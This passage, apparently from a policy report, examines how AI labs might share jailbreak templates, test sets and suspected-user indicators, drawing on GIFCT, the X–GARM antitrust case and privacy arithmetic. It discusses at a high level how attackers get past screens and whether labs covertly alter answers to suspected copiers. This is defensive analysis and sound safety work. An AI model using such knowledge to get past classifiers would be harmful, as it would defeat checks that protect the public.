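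Suppose an attacker tries five labs in turn, and each has a 60% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a warning from the first lab raised the chance of refusal to 90% at each of the other four, that chance would rise to 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or about 39%. The improvement depends on the other labs recognising the attacker. An attacker who switches to a new email address and payment card faces the original odds again. Resellers make it easier to avoid recognition because they strip out user information before passing on a request.

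#### The same items recur

Hash matching worked after the Christchurch attack because people kept uploading the same variants of the video. AI labs see the same jailbreak templates and uploaded files repeatedly, but their models' answers rarely recur, so labs have a strong case for sharing a list of inputs and a weak one for sharing a list of outputs.

A recurring jailbreak may still not need a permanent entry in a shared database. If a lab retrains its model to resist the jailbreak's template, it no longer has to look for copies. A platform has no equivalent fix for a murder video, because every copy is as objectionable as the first.

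#### Shared judgements are right

Nobody has published an independent error rate for the GIFCT database. The music video listed there and the police cartoon in Meta's own bank show that wrong entries can get past companies with experienced reviewers.

Sharing jailbreaks should work better than GIFCT's sharing of video hashes, because each lab that receives a jailbreak can test it. But a successful test shows only that the prompt works, and a rule that blocks everything similar could also block researchers who discuss it. Shared judgements about people are likely to be less reliable than GIFCT's judgements about videos, because a private conversation may be fiction, a joke or something written on a bad day, and the lab receiving the judgement doesn't see the conversation.

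#### Members act on matches with care

Facebook automatically blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video at upload in the first 24 hours, although it had earlier promised to review matches. AI labs have even less time for review, because a platform can hide a video for an hour while somebody looks at it, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. Software will therefore almost always make the first decision.

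When a conversation produces a match, a lab can send it to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing immediately, and involve a person only if the lab is considering a ban. A lab that refuses based on the match alone repeats the mistake of platforms that delete matched content without anyone reviewing it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers, which makes the answers less useful as training data. This would be worse for a wrongly suspected user than a refusal, because the user wouldn't know the answers had been altered and so would have no reason to appeal. If five labs did this because of the same wrong entry, the user couldn't discover the problem by comparing the labs' answers.

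The case for sharing is strongest for jailbreaks and test sets. It is moderate for hashes of uploaded files, which labs can already share through the GIFCT database, and much weaker for a general exchange of suspected extremists' account details.

### Objections and replies

#### One blind spot for everyone

If every lab uses the same classifier, a jailbreak that gets past it works against all of them. Platforms that share lists have the same problem of correlated error, but for AI labs the case against sharing is weaker than it first appears.

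Someone who wants bomb-making instructions needs only one lab's screen to fail, so five different screens give that person more chances than one shared screen. Suppose an attacker has one attempt at each of five labs, and each lab's screen has a 5% chance of failing. If the screens fail independently, the attacker gets past at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If all five labs use the same screen, and it fails for all of them or for none, the probability is 5%. A good shared classifier also helps most at the lab with the weakest screen, which is where attackers will go.

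The objection to a shared screen becomes stronger over time. Attackers can concentrate all their effort on one target, and once they find a weakness, every lab using the screen is exposed until someone distributes a fix. A shared screen also does more harm to innocent users. If one chatbot wrongly refuses a teacher's request, the teacher can normally try another, but that doesn't help if they all refuse for the same reason.

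A reasonable compromise is for labs to share examples and test sets while each trains its own classifier. The classifiers will still share some weaknesses because they learn from the same examples, but fewer than if every lab used the same classifier. Small companies that can't train a good classifier are better off with a shared one than with none.

#### Competition law and the GARM case

Competitors that agree not to do business with someone may be breaking competition law. In 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large advertisers, alleging that they had used the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to organise an illegal boycott. The federation had started GARM in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. It closed GARM in August 2024, after X sued.

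In March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas dismissed the case because X had not shown harm under federal antitrust law. X and the federation still settled in July, and the federation promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

X is still pursuing its case against ten advertisers, and told the appeals court that it involves "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026)). The US Department of Justice took X's side in August (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026)). The advertisers answer that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought it (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The appeal was still pending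 in early November.

GARM had been closed for 19 months when the judge dismissed X's case, so a cooperative programme can disappear even if its founders win the initial ruling. The dismissal also doesn't establish that such cooperation is legal, because it depended on whether X had suffered the kind of harm its claim required.

For AI labs, the antitrust risk probably depends on what they share. Someone who is refused help with a bomb by five labs is unlikely to sue over lost business. But a start-up that loses access to all the leading models because a shared list identifies it as copying them could argue that its competitors had agreed to shut it out. That would be a more natural antitrust complaint than X's, since the advertisers were X's customers, not its competitors. The labs can reduce the risk by sharing evidence and letting each company decide how to respond, as GIFCT does.

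OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and Lehane compared the cooperation to that between airlines. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently see more risk, since Claims Journal reports that they proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By September their bill had become part of an annual defence bill, but Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI measure before the end of the year. Even if it became law, the exemption would not cover warnings about an ordinary extremist with a knife.

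#### Privacy

A shared list of suspicious users would be more intrusive than a list of videos, and it would contain many innocent people. Suppose a lab has ten million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and its monitor flags 90% of those and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 90 of the people planning violence and about 1,000 innocent users. If the lab banned all these accounts and shared them with four other labs that did the same, the 1,000 innocent users would lose access to five chatbots.

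If trained staff first read the flagged conversations and kept 90% of the real cases but only 5% of the false ones, the lab would share information about 81 real planners and 50 innocent users. That is much better, but staff would read the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people.

Labs can share a great deal without identifying anyone, including jailbreak templates, test sets and policies, if they first remove personal details from the examples. They could share account indicators only in cases serious enough to justify a report to the police, though the report might then do more good than a warning to competitors.

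#### Pressure from governments

European governments pushed platforms into building their shared hash list, and American agencies now openly urge AI labs to exchange intelligence. The planned standards authority also follows government pressure. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, according to 李 (2026) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

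So far this pressure has been about whether the labs cooperate, and there is no evidence that officials have chosen particular entries. That could change as the exchange grows, because the Frontier Model Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments. A shared list of accounts would be far more useful than a list of jailbreaks to a government that wanted to know who asks chatbots about a banned opposition group.

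The Forum worries that companies will share less if telling other labs about a weakness automatically creates a duty to report it to a regulator. That concern is sensible for near misses, but it would be wrong for six companies to know about a serious danger while the regulator doesn't. The Forum recommends separate channels for serious incidents and early warnings. The law could then require a lab to report any serious incident, whether or not it had told other labs.

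#### Small and open-weight developers

Platforms' experience suggests that small companies gain the most from shared lists, yet the labs have shared mainly with one another. The Forum's exchange began with six of the largest AI developers. The standards authority might also leave out Meta and many open-weight developers at first, and 李 reports fears that it could become a barrier to entry. Safety standards that only the founders can afford to meet could protect them from competition.

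Labs have good reason to limit access to some of the material, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 6% with six recipients and 63% with 100. The labs could therefore release old jailbreaks, policies and test sets widely, and share new jailbreaks only within a small group until the affected models have been fixed.

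Inviting more AI developers to take part won't be enough. GIFCT's working group notes that small AI companies have taken little part in joint safety measures and often lack resources. Open-weight developers can't see what people do with the models they release, so they have no use for account indicators. But they could use shared test sets before release, and companies that host open models could screen prompts with the same jailbreak list as the large labs.

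### Design choices for a shared system

Organisations that work on sharing proposed some of the safeguards in the table, and others are inferences from what went wrong on platforms.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope and a list of permitted uses | Shared lists tend to expand, and competitors could misuse the information | The Frontier Model Forum recommends and practises both |
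| Recorded provenance | Nobody can tell why an entry exists or who suggested it | Inference, extending BSR's advice to label GIFCT entries that governments suggest |
| Expiry dates | Old entries cause false matches after they stop being useful | Inference |
| Mandatory feedback | GIFCT members comment on only about 2% of hashes | Inference |
| Suspension and recall | Meta's cartoon stayed listed after 210 successful appeals | Inference, based on Meta's "circuit breaker" |
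| Outside audit | Companies check their own entries | Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion proposed independent oversight of hash lists, and applying it to AI labs is an inference |

Scope comes first because it determines how much the other safeguards must cover. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow agreement brings together the teams who can fix a problem and avoids sending them information they can't use. A body for AI labs could start with jailbreaks and test sets, and require a public decision with written reasons before adding another category. The exchange has grown to include model copying, which shows why that decision should be public.

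Each entry should record who contributed it, when, on what evidence, whether a person or a classifier made the judgement, and whether a government suggested it. Each lab should also record what it did with the entry. If it used a jailbreak example to train a classifier, deleting the example later won't undo the training, so the lab needs to know which classifiers to retrain.

Expiry dates for shared entries should depend on the material. Phone companies reassign numbers, and thousands of people may share a network address, so an old account indicator can point to the wrong person. Such an indicator might expire after 90 days unless the contributor reconfirms it. A jailbreak could stay on the list for six months after its last confirmed use. If labs added 1,000 jailbreaks a month and never deleted any, they would have 24,000 after two years. If only a fifth of those older than six months were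 still in use, expiry would cut the list to 9,600. If each entry were about equally likely to cause a false match, the shorter list would cause 60% fewer of them.

Mandatory feedback could be limited to a random one in 20 of each lab's matches. For each one, the lab would report whether the entry was right and whether the match caused a wrong refusal. A lab with 10,000 matches a month would review 500, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. Because the sample is random, it would provide a usable error rate, which GIFCT's voluntary comments can't provide.

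If two labs reported that an entry was wrong, the system could suspend it until its contributor had checked it. When a contributor withdraws an entry, the system should notify every lab that acted on it, and those labs should reverse any bans that depended on it. Users would also need a way to request a review. A lab that bans someone because of a shared indicator should tell them so, and if they appeal successfully, it should inform the other labs so that they don't have to appeal to each one separately.

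Outside auditors could check shared jailbreaks more easily than GIFCT's hashes, because they could rerun a sample of the jailbreaks on the affected models. To check account indicators, they would have to read the original conversations at the contributing lab, so the lab should keep them for as long as the indicator is active. The planned standards authority intends to certify auditors for AI labs and could add audits of shared lists to their work. But the three labs planning the authority would also be among the main contributors to such lists, so the auditors should be able to publish their findings without the labs' approval.
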